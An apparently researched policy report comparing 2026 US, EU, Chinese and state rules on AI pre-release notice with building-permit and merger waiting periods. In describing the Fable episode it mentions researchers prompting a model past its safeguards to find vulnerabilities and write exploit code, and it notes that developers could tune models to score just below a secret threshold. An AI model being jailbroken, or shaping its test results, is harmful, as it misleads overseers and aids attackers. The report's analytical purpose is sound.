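# AI release notice compared with waiting periods for mergers, drugs, chemicals, radio equipment and software flaws

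## What a waiting period consists of

Pre-release notice of artificial intelligence means that a developer tells a government about a new AI model, or lets officials try it, before offering it more widely. This mostly applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. In the United States, under the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give federal agencies access to certain models for up to 30 days before outside partners get them. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Is 30 days a long or short time, and what can a government do with it?

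People tend to look to industries that already have waiting periods, because governments have handled drug applications and merger filings for decades and frontier models for only a few years. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, wanted models proven safe before release "just like an FDA drug", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). (The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, approves medicines in the United States.) The technology industry and other parts of the White House pushed back, as the think tank CSIS recounts in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*.

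The 30 days in the executive order are voluntary, and the order gives no agency authority to hold a model back. Companies planning a large merger in the United States also face a 30-day period, but they typically may not close the deal until it ends, as the think tank ITIF explains in *Comments to DOJ and FTC Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification and Report Form* (2026).

### The parts of a clock

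An ordinary building permit has nearly all the parts of the larger regimes, and its small scale makes them easy to see. Together, the permit rules in England and California include an example of each part.

The *trigger* is the event or threshold that makes notice due and starts the count. Under the law reproduced in LegiScan's *California Residential Private Permitting Review Act* (2025), the count for a small residential building starts once the application is complete. The law gives the city up to 15 business days to decide whether an application is complete, so that much time can pass before the count starts.

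AI rules need a threshold as well as a triggering event, since no authority wants notice of every model. The usual proxy for capability is the amount of computation used in training. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning; the full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, regardless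 of when the model is released, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the EU's AI Act. The developer may then argue that the model lacks the capabilities that the threshold is meant to indicate.

The *contents of the notice* determine what the authority can find out. A "full plans" application in Manchester must include detailed drawings, supporting calculations and specifications, according to Manchester City Council's *Submit a full plans application*. The possible contents vary more for an AI model. Under SB 53, a large developer publishes summaries of its own risk assessments, which show what the developer reports having tested. Access to the model itself lets officials run their own tests.

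The *length* of a waiting period can be a floor, the least time the authority must get, or a ceiling, the most it may get. For small projects in England, a builder can file a short "building notice" and start work two days later, according to *Building regulations approval*, the British government's guide. Those two days are a floor. A builder who files full plans can expect a decision within five weeks, or two months if the builder consents, and that is a ceiling. "Up to 30 days" in the executive order is also a ceiling, so a developer who hands over a model three days ahead has kept within the wording. How much the authority can do in that time also depends on its staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main testing unit for AI, had about 30 people in May 2026, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026), so it can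 do less in thirty days than a large agency can.

*Pausing the clock* means stopping or restarting the waiting period, usually because the authority wants more information. For example, when a Californian builder using a private checker submits corrected plans, the city's waiting period starts again. A short waiting period with generous pauses may in practice take longer than a long one with none, which is one reason not to trust the stated length.

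Waiting periods also differ in the authority's *powers during the wait*. A Californian city can issue the permit, or refuse it in writing and list what the plans would need to comply. An authority that cannot refuse can still read, test and warn others. This may be very useful if the notice is meant to let hospitals and banks repair their software before a capable hacking tool is released, but it is much less useful if the authority concludes that the product should not be released at all.

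The *default at expiry* is what happens if the authority has done nothing when the period ends. One California statute has two defaults. If the city has not ruled on a complete application within 30 business days, the builder gains only the right to hire a private engineer or architect to check the plans. If that person swears that the plans comply and the city does not respond within another 10 business days, the law treats the permit as approved. *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), the European law on service businesses, requires authorities to tell applicants at the outset when silence will count as approval. The default probably matters more than the length of the period, because an overworked office will let unchecked products through if silence means yes and hold up harmless ones if it means no.

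A waiting period also needs a *penalty for going early*, or waiting is effectively voluntary. English builders who break the rules may have to correct the work or pay a fine. The last component is *powers after release*. A local authority in England can approve unauthorised work in retrospect, sometimes after ordering alterations. This is possible because an inspector can still examine the building.

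In the English example, the five weeks for full plans are a *review clock*, a deadline for the authority's own decision. The waiting period, during which the builder may not go ahead, is much shorter. Manchester lets work begin two days after the application, at the builder's risk, since the work may not comply if the council later finds a fault. Haringey Council's *Type of application required* gives the same rule in London for everything except higher-risk buildings. Both periods run at the same time on one extension, so quoting five weeks as the delay to building would overstate it by more than a month.

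### Notice, waiting, approval and private certification

Four arrangements go by similar names in the AI debate, and people who agree on "30 days" may have different ones in mind.

Under *notice only*, the developer must tell the authority and may then proceed. The lead time, meaning the time between notice and release, can be zero. SB 53 comes close to this type, though its report goes to the public. The developer must publish the report "before, or concurrently with" making a new frontier model available to third parties, so publishing it at launch is enough. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which credits the New York Times, some US officials in spring 2026 favoured a stronger version in which the government would see new models first but could not block them.

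*Notice with a waiting period* also bars the notifier from going ahead until a set date. The bar then ends automatically unless the authority has acted, so the burden of acting falls on the authority. The merger waiting period works this way, and so does the English building notice, on a very small scale.

Under *approval*, the burden falls on the applicant, because the activity stays barred until the authority agrees. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes a possible scheme for AI, modeled on the regulation of aviation, drugs and nuclear power. It would require approval before training, before the release of a model's weights and before access through a programming interface, so approval could come long before any product exists. But approval need not always involve a long study of each case. In *The Permit Power Revisited*, Biber and Ruhl (2016) distinguish specific permits,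 for which an agency gathers facts about one applicant's plans, from general permits, which allow a whole category of activity in advance. They explain in The Regulatory Review's *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State* that the burdens of a general permit are minimal. To its holder, a general permit may feel much like notice.

The default at expiry can also turn an approval requirement into a waiting period. California's building permit is nominally an approval, but once the private checker's favourable report is in, the builder can go ahead if ten business days pass without an answer.

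*Certification by a private body* hands the checking to someone outside government. English builders may choose a registered private approver, who informs the local authority and negotiates the fee directly with the builder. A checker who depends on the applicant for work has a reason to be lenient. To guard against this, California requires the checker to hold a professional licence, have no financial stake in the permit, and make the sworn statement under penalty of perjury. England bars private approvers from handling higher-risk buildings and sends those to a state regulator. In AI, outside evaluators already test some models before release, but SB 53 gives them no power to clear one. A large developer need only disclose how far it involved them.

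### What counts as release

A waiting period that ends at release needs a definition of release, and AI models have several possible ones. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges them from fully closed to fully open. Suppose that a developer's staff start using a new model on 1 March. The developer notifies a government on 1 April, gives the model to selected partners on 1 May, sells access from 1 June and posts the weights for download on 1 September. The government has 30, 61 or 153 days' notice, depending on whether release means partner access, paid access or downloadable weights. If release means internal use, the notice came a month after release.

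Internal use is the hardest to cover with a waiting period. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Companies often run these versions with fewer safeguards than the public ones, and may let them write code or start training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. Some of the risk therefore arises before any waiting period tied to outside release has ended.

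Internal deployment may have no single date, because a company can move from experimenting with a model to relying on it daily in small steps. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, retrains daily through February and has substantially changed by March, without any one step large enough to require a new disclosure. SB 53 ties reporting to the calendar by having large developers send the state a summary of their assessments of internal risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The statute also calls for them to review those assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but does not define the word. The European Commission counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as when the model is essential to a service the company sells.

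Release to *selected partners* has a clearer date. Anthropic did this in spring 2026 with its Mythos model, which it gave to a handful of companies because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The window in the executive order closes when partners receive the model, not at public release. The public usually gets a model only after the partners do, so the delay to the open market can exceed 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The purpose of sharing a model can also matter. Under SB 53, giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation is not deployment, so a developer can send it out for testing without triggering the duties that come with release.

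With *paid access through a service*, customers send requests to a model that stays on computers the developer controls. The developer can watch for misuse and cut users off, which is the purpose of what researchers call structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the idea. If an authority discovers a problem in the second month, it can still ask the developer to restrict the model, or order it to do so if it has that power.

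*Downloadable weights* remove that possibility. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model or retrain it to drop its safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer cannot close a model after releasing its weights, though it can open a closed one later. A repaired version helps only where users choose to install it. OpenAI spread the release of its GPT-2 model over nine months in 2019 while it studied possible harms, but a developer may not control the release date. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, intending to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

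*Directive 2006/123/EC* was written for service businesses, but it contains a test that fits the difference between hosted models and models with public weights. A government may require authorisation in advance only if, among other conditions, a less restrictive measure would not work, in particular because a later inspection would come too late to be effective. An inspection after release can still lead to a correction if the model is hosted, but once the weights are public it can at most inform the next decision, so an authority has to do any preventive work in the days before release.

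## Notice windows for AI models at the end of 2026

Executive Order 14409 is the only AI rule now in force that sets a window measured in days before a release. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Section 3, which covers frontier models, takes up less than a page of the Federal Register.

### Section 3, clause by clause

The section gave three departments 60 days to design a test and a framework for using it. The deadline was 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The three are the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They must consult the Commerce Department.

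Under clause (a), the agencies must build a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order leaves "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others. Taken literally, that phrase refers to setting the threshold. Clause (b) lets a developer "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a particular model meets the threshold, but it doesn't name the official who decides. Presumably the NSA's director makes both decisions, and BGR describes the director as having the final determination.

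Because the trigger is a capability rather than a count of training operations, a developer cannot tell from its own records whether a model meets the threshold. It has to ask the agencies or rely on the assessments they choose to share. The test also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws would fall outside the framework.

Clause (b) describes the framework, which is voluntary throughout. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access if it is, and help choose the trusted partners that get the model next. The order does not define access, which could mean an account on the developer's servers, a version with the safeguards switched off, or a copy of the weights. Testers would learn very different amounts from each. Most of the detail protects the developer, with requirements on confidentiality,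 security, insider risk, intellectual property and disclosure. Nothing requires the developer to hand over its own test results or officials to tell the developer what they found.

Access lasts "for a period of up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Summaries tend to omit that 30 days is the maximum and that the period comes before release to trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service describes "a window of 30 days", and the law firm HSF Kramer describes access before public release.

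Suppose a developer plans to release a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. It could give the government access on 1 September, 30 days before the partners and 61 days before the public. It could also wait until 28 September, three days before the partners and 34 days before the public, and still keep to the order. The days are counted back from a date that the developer "plans", so the developer effectively sets both ends of the window. The partner stage has no stated length.

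Under clause (c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The administration probably had little choice. As Just Security points out, it could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing statute to rely on, and the order invokes none.

The disclaimer also applies only to "this section", and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal authority. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law against a model without contradicting the order, and it did so ten days later. Under section 5, the order also creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer who felt that the voluntary framework had become compulsory would need another law to sue under.

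### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign the 90-day version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The signed order uses 30 days, which is less than 90 but more than the 14 that some industry officials wanted.

BGR compared the texts and found only one other notable change, which added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the result a minor win for the technology industry. He thought Sacks had won the delay but lost on the larger issue, because the government still defines which models count and has a say in who gets them early.

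The order gives no reason for choosing 30 days, and the sequence of figures looks more like bargaining than an estimate of how long testing takes. The change may also matter less than it appears to, because all three figures were ceilings on voluntary access. A lower ceiling mainly limits what officials can reasonably ask for. For example, the May draft would have supported an NSA official's request for ten weeks with a model, which is longer than the signed order allows.

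### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final. It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House also would not say who had seen the text.

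The one provision of the framework to become public explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). This is consistent with the order, which covers only the period before release.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September it narrowed the request to the framework, the terms for companies joining a new government clearinghouse for software flaws, the documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the arrangement.

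The Office of the National Cyber Director answered on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and was withholding every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The index of the records lists a seven-page Word document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The office cited exemptions for classified information, for material that other statutes protect, and for privileged or internal deliberations. It withheld the records despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

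The index also lists a draft of the executive order dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing. If anyone recorded why 90 days became 30, the explanation may be in that draft.

As a result, outsiders in November 2026 could not check whether the framework keeps the order's 30 days, shortens them, or adds a set period for the partner stage. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with other governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests some American models before release.

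Keeping the test secret seems reasonable. A published hacking benchmark would show other governments what American intelligence considers dangerous, and developers could tune their models to score just below the threshold. The case for keeping the procedure secret is weaker. Developers can plan around a 30-day period without knowing the test questions, but they need to know whom to contact, what to submit and when to expect an answer.

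Large companies have previewed the secret rules, but open-source developers were largely left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the rules published.

### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

Officials were testing models before the order existed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models "prior to and following their public release". Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which runs the tests, announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Helpers Blog's *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026). The Washington Examiner describes the idea as an early alert system, covering most of the frontier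 companies.

The phrase "prior to" does not specify a number of days, so a developer could hand over a model the day before launch and still keep its commitment. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements also did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. However, the access continues after release, when users may find a weakness that the testers missed.

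The two channels overlap, but CAISI is a civilian body with a general interest in testing, whereas the executive order puts an intelligence agency in charge of a test for hacking ability. In June Anthropic offered more than either arrangement had required. For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised early access to the model and its safeguards, along with technical staff to work beside the government's testers. The commitments, set out in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), do not specify a number of days either. Anthropic published them at the end of a dispute that had taken its best models offline for more than two weeks.

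### The export-control order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners doing defensive security work.

By Anthropic's account, the US government had plenty of notice. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes weeks of work with the government, Britain's institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had also told officials about the release date several times and that they had not objected.

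The objection came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. On Thursday evening it called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

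Accounts of Friday differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take down both models because of an unspecified national security threat. According to Fortune (2026), a source familiar with the company said nobody had mentioned such a threat before. Both accounts could be partly true if the morning's conversation was about a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) and nobody used the phrase "national security" until 1 p.m.

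The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. HSF Kramer writes that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, but Axios' timeline links the 90 minutes to the phone call, about four hours before the order. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell a single company that it needs an export licence without the usual public rulemaking. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to either model, wherever that person lived. Commerce also threatened criminal charges in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

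Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that Commerce relied on. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce applied that regulation to every foreigner, which the firm called "without precedent".

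Someone who types a question into a hosted model may not be receiving an export, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software, without a transfer of the technology itself, is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

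Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best available reply, which is that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training on the answers, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. But under export rules, releasing compiled software to a foreigner inside the United States is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The essay suggests that access to a model should probably be treated the same way.

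In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more favourable, calling the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He argued that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained what someone needs to build a cyberweapon. The letter, however, targeted the models rather than particular answers.

Four House members from both parties also asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 act requires. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, they asked what criteria would lead the department to lift the order, and on what timeline. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, whereas Anthropic negotiated.

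On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July, 19 days after it had become unavailable. The department acted after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, according to DW. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

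Accounts differ on how dangerous the flaw was. Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyberweapon operable. Anthropic ran the same tasks on older and weaker models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the one working demonstration. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was far out of proportion. Most of the evidence therefore comes from Anthropic's side, but it is specific, and the government has published nothing comparable.

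For the design of notice periods, the order of events matters more than the severity of the flaw. Officials had advance notice and a chance to test, but they acted on a finding that came from a private company two days after launch. The power they used was unrelated to a notice period, and it worked only because Fable ran on servers that Anthropic controlled.

### The limit on GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government before the model's planned release. On 26 June the company announced that, at the government's request, it would at first give the model only to a small group of trusted partners. It told the government who the partners were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that day that the company had been planning an open launch.

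OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls this a short-term step and argues against making it the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including defenders of computer systems. General release followed on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), so the public waited 13 days.

Those 13 days fall in the partner stage, for which the executive order sets no time limit. A developer that had given the government its full 30 days could still have faced the same request and a further delay of any length. OpenAI did not mention a legal order in its announcement. It could presumably have refused, but that may not have looked attractive two weeks after the letter to Anthropic.

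### Whether this amounts to licensing

Many observers concluded that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case, arguing that several government actions together create a licence, though none does so alone. The government sets a secret standard, influences who gets a model early, has shown that it can take a model away, and gave OpenAI what Axios called a green light. Critics on the other side of politics agree. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as having established an involuntary preapproval regime, and treats the Fable and GPT-5.6 episodes as confirmation.

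Officials' statements support this reading. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration, so that the government could first make sure its own systems were ready. Whatever the process is called, it has a trigger and a condition for release. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

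The administration responds that the framework is voluntary and that the June order addressed one company's behaviour. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. According to Sacks, officials asked the company to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort when it refused. Officials also said they did not consider other models national security threats, because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos.

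This explains why the government acted against Anthropic, if one accepts its version of that Friday. It does little to help other companies, which were likely to reach the level of Mythos soon and still had no published standard for judging whether their safeguards were good enough. HSF Kramer advises that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out of the voluntary framework.

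"Licensing" may make the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. An applicant for a licence can usually read the standard, expect a decision by some date and appeal against a refusal, but a frontier developer in June 2026 could do none of these. Axios' *AI+ Government* instead uses the phrase "shadow AI policy" for a series of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. The public evidence comes from two companies in a single month, before the framework existed. The framework may have made the process more predictable since August, or stricter, but its text is secret, so neither its defenders nor its critics can show which.

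### Europe, China, California and New York

The European Commission may hear of a model months before release, but it learns little at that point. The two-week deadline for notice depends on training rather than launch. Developers often know early that a model will reach the threshold because they reserve computing power well in advance. If a developer realises on 1 February that a model will reach the threshold and releases it on 1 July, the notice is due by 15 February, four and a half months before release. If the developer first realises this ten days before launch, the deadline falls after the launch. The notice must show that the model meets the threshold, but it need not include any tests of what the model can do.

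Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI report their tests in a "model report". They must give it to the Commission's AI Office by the time they put the model on the market, so no advance notice is guaranteed. The full report can come up to 15 business days late if they supply an interim report at launch.

The Commission's main powers apply after release and do not require a developer to wait before launching. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

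China comes closest to requiring approval. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and make a filing. The older algorithm rules they refer to let a company file up to ten working days after its service starts and give the regulator 30 working days to register a complete filing. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China has expected providers of generative services to complete a separate filing before they open to the public. It therefore has notice of a release for as long as its review takes, which can be several months.

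The Chinese review mainly covers training data and whether the service produces forbidden content, so it would not necessarily reveal a model's hacking ability. It applies only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can use a model internally while it waits.

California's SB 53 does not guarantee the state notice before a model's release, though the state might learn of a model early if a developer's regular summary of internal risk covers one that it uses but has not released. After release, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but the law does not let any official postpone a launch.

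New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach to reports at launch and shortens the usual deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. The act is not yet in force at the end of 2026, so it does not yet entitle New York to any notice of a model. Congress could still override both state laws. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan discussion draft from June would temporarily override certain state rules on AI.

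## The 30-day wait before large mergers

No American notice rule for AI makes a developer hold a model back while officials examine it. Companies planning a large merger have had to wait since 1978, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) put the Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976 into effect. The act, section 18a of title 15 of the US Code, requires both notice and a waiting period. It did not change which mergers are illegal. The FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division already enforced the Clayton Act's ban on mergers that may substantially lessen competition, but they often acted too late.

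### Why Congress wanted notice

Before the act, the agencies had no reliable way to learn that two companies planned to merge. Senator Philip Hart complained in 1975 that they had to read the newspapers, and that if the Wall Street Journal missed a deal, they might miss it too. *How to Get Away with Merger*, by the economist Thomas Wollmann, quotes the remark and describes the "midnight mergers" of the period, in which rivals combined quietly and hoped to have thoroughly integrated their businesses by the time anyone noticed.

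Companies also gained by closing mergers quickly and then dragging out the lawsuit. El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in one market, and the government's challenge took 17 years and seven trips to the Supreme Court. *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019) cites this example from Wollmann's work.

Even a government victory in court might not restore competition. *Merger Antitrust Law* (Collins 2026), a guide for law students at Georgetown, explains that by the time of a judgment, the buyer may have dismissed key staff, sold factories and ended research programmes. Peter Rodino, the act's main sponsor in the House, compared separating the merged companies to trying to "unscramble an omelet", and courts often declined to order it.

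In *The Effectiveness of Relief Decrees in Antimerger Cases* (1967), the economist Kenneth Elzinga used the files of the two agencies to examine 39 cases that the government had won or settled. He judged each remedy by whether it had produced an independent company that could survive. By that standard, the remedy was successful in 6 cases, sufficient in 4, deficient in 8 and unsuccessful in 21. When he also counted how long the remedy took, more than three quarters of the cases fell into the lowest group. He later published an article on the subject, *The Antimerger Law: Pyrrhic Victories?* (1969).

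Some of the failures were practical. Officials struggled to rebuild a company that another had absorbed, to decide which parts the buyer should sell, and to find someone suitable to take them. They often settled for orders restricting how the merged company did business, which Elzinga found ineffective and hard to enforce. He graded the cases himself and the sample is small, but 29 of the 39 results were poor, so most would still be poor if several grades were wrong. The study doesn't show that a waiting period would have done better, but it explains why Elzinga discussed compulsory notice nine years before Congress adopted it.

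### From filing to closing

Most small deals need no filing. The main threshold in 2026 is $133.9 million, and the FTC adjusts it each year in line with gross national product. It applies to the value of everything the buyer would hold in the target after the deal, including earlier purchases, so an investor just below the threshold could need to file before buying one more share. The size of the companies also matters for some deals, and the act exempts certain kinds of transaction.

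If a deal qualifies, the buyer and the seller each file a form with both agencies describing the deal, the company and its industry. Each company must also attach business documents, which Collins considers the most important part of the filing in most cases.

The waiting period usually starts once both sides have filed. In a tender offer, where the buyer makes its offer directly to the target's shareholders, the buyer's filing is enough. Otherwise the target could block an unwanted takeover by never filing.

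The companies must then wait 30 calendar days, or 15 for a cash tender offer or a sale out of bankruptcy. The agencies spend part of this time deciding which of them, if either, will investigate. Neither wants to investigate most deals. When both do, as sometimes happens in technology and health care, they can spend days of the waiting period negotiating. The staff assigned to the case ask the companies for extra material, hear their arguments, and call customers and competitors.

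Companies can request *early termination*, which lets the agencies end the wait for a harmless deal before the 30 days are up. Between fiscal years 2016 and 2020 the agencies granted roughly three quarters of these requests, according to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. They suspended the practice in February 2021 and restored it four years later, according to American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back* (2026). In fiscal 2023 they granted none of 780 requests, so even companies whose deals raised no concerns waited the full 30 days. In fiscal 2025 they granted 265 of 911, although the practice was still suspended for the first four months of that year.

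Agencies sometimes need a little more time with a deal that looks acceptable. The FTC holds that the parties cannot extend the wait by agreement because the statute fixes its length. Instead, the buyer can withdraw its filing and refile, which starts a new 30 days. If it refiles within two business days, it pays no second fee.

If a deal looks more serious, the agency issues a *second request*, a demand for further documents, data and written answers. It must do so before the initial wait ends, and can do so only once for each party, so it tends to ask for everything it might need. Unlike a subpoena, a second request does not legally oblige the companies to answer, but they cannot lawfully close the deal until the waiting period ends. That period continues until both have substantially complied, and then usually for another 30 days, or 10 for a cash tender offer.

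This arrangement makes the companies largely responsible for the length of the pause. It also leaves room for argument about when they have answered enough, because the act does not define "substantial compliance" and no court has settled the question. The issue nearly reached a ruling in 2005, when the FTC challenged Blockbuster's response during its hostile bid for the rival rental chain Hollywood Video. Blockbuster was in a hurry and willing to fight, and the FTC quickly settled for a short extension. Collins, who was Blockbuster's lead lawyer, cites the case as an example of the leverage companies get from being able to go to court.

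The agency can rarely finish its work in the last 30 days, so it usually asks for a *timing agreement*, a contract in which the companies promise to wait longer before closing the merger. They often agree to another 30 or 60 days, because if they refuse, the agency may stop discussing a settlement and prepare to sue.

In July 2026 the Justice Department published a model agreement with an optional faster track. Companies that choose it first hand over a limited set of documents that the department thinks could decide the matter. Senior officials meet them within 21 days, and within another 14 days say whether they will drop the case, narrow it or insist on full compliance. On either track, the companies promise to wait at least 60 days after complying, to give 14 days' warning before closing and, if the department sues, not to close until after a judgment that permits the deal. They also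 give up the right to ask a court whether they have complied. Collins calls that a deal-breaker and expects few companies to sign.

Together, these steps can stretch the 30-day wait to nine months before the agency has to persuade a judge of anything. Suppose two companies file on 1 April 2026. The wait would end on 1 May, but the buyer withdraws its form on 30 April and refiles on 4 May, which moves the end to 3 June. On 2 June the agency issues a second request. The companies finish answering on 2 November, so the statutory wait ends on 2 December, but a timing agreement like the Justice Department's keeps them from closing until 1 January 2027.

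### The agencies have to sue

To stop a merger, the FTC or the Justice Department must obtain an injunction from a federal district court. If the waiting period ends and nobody has sued, the companies may complete the merger. The European Commission, by contrast, can forbid a merger on its own authority.

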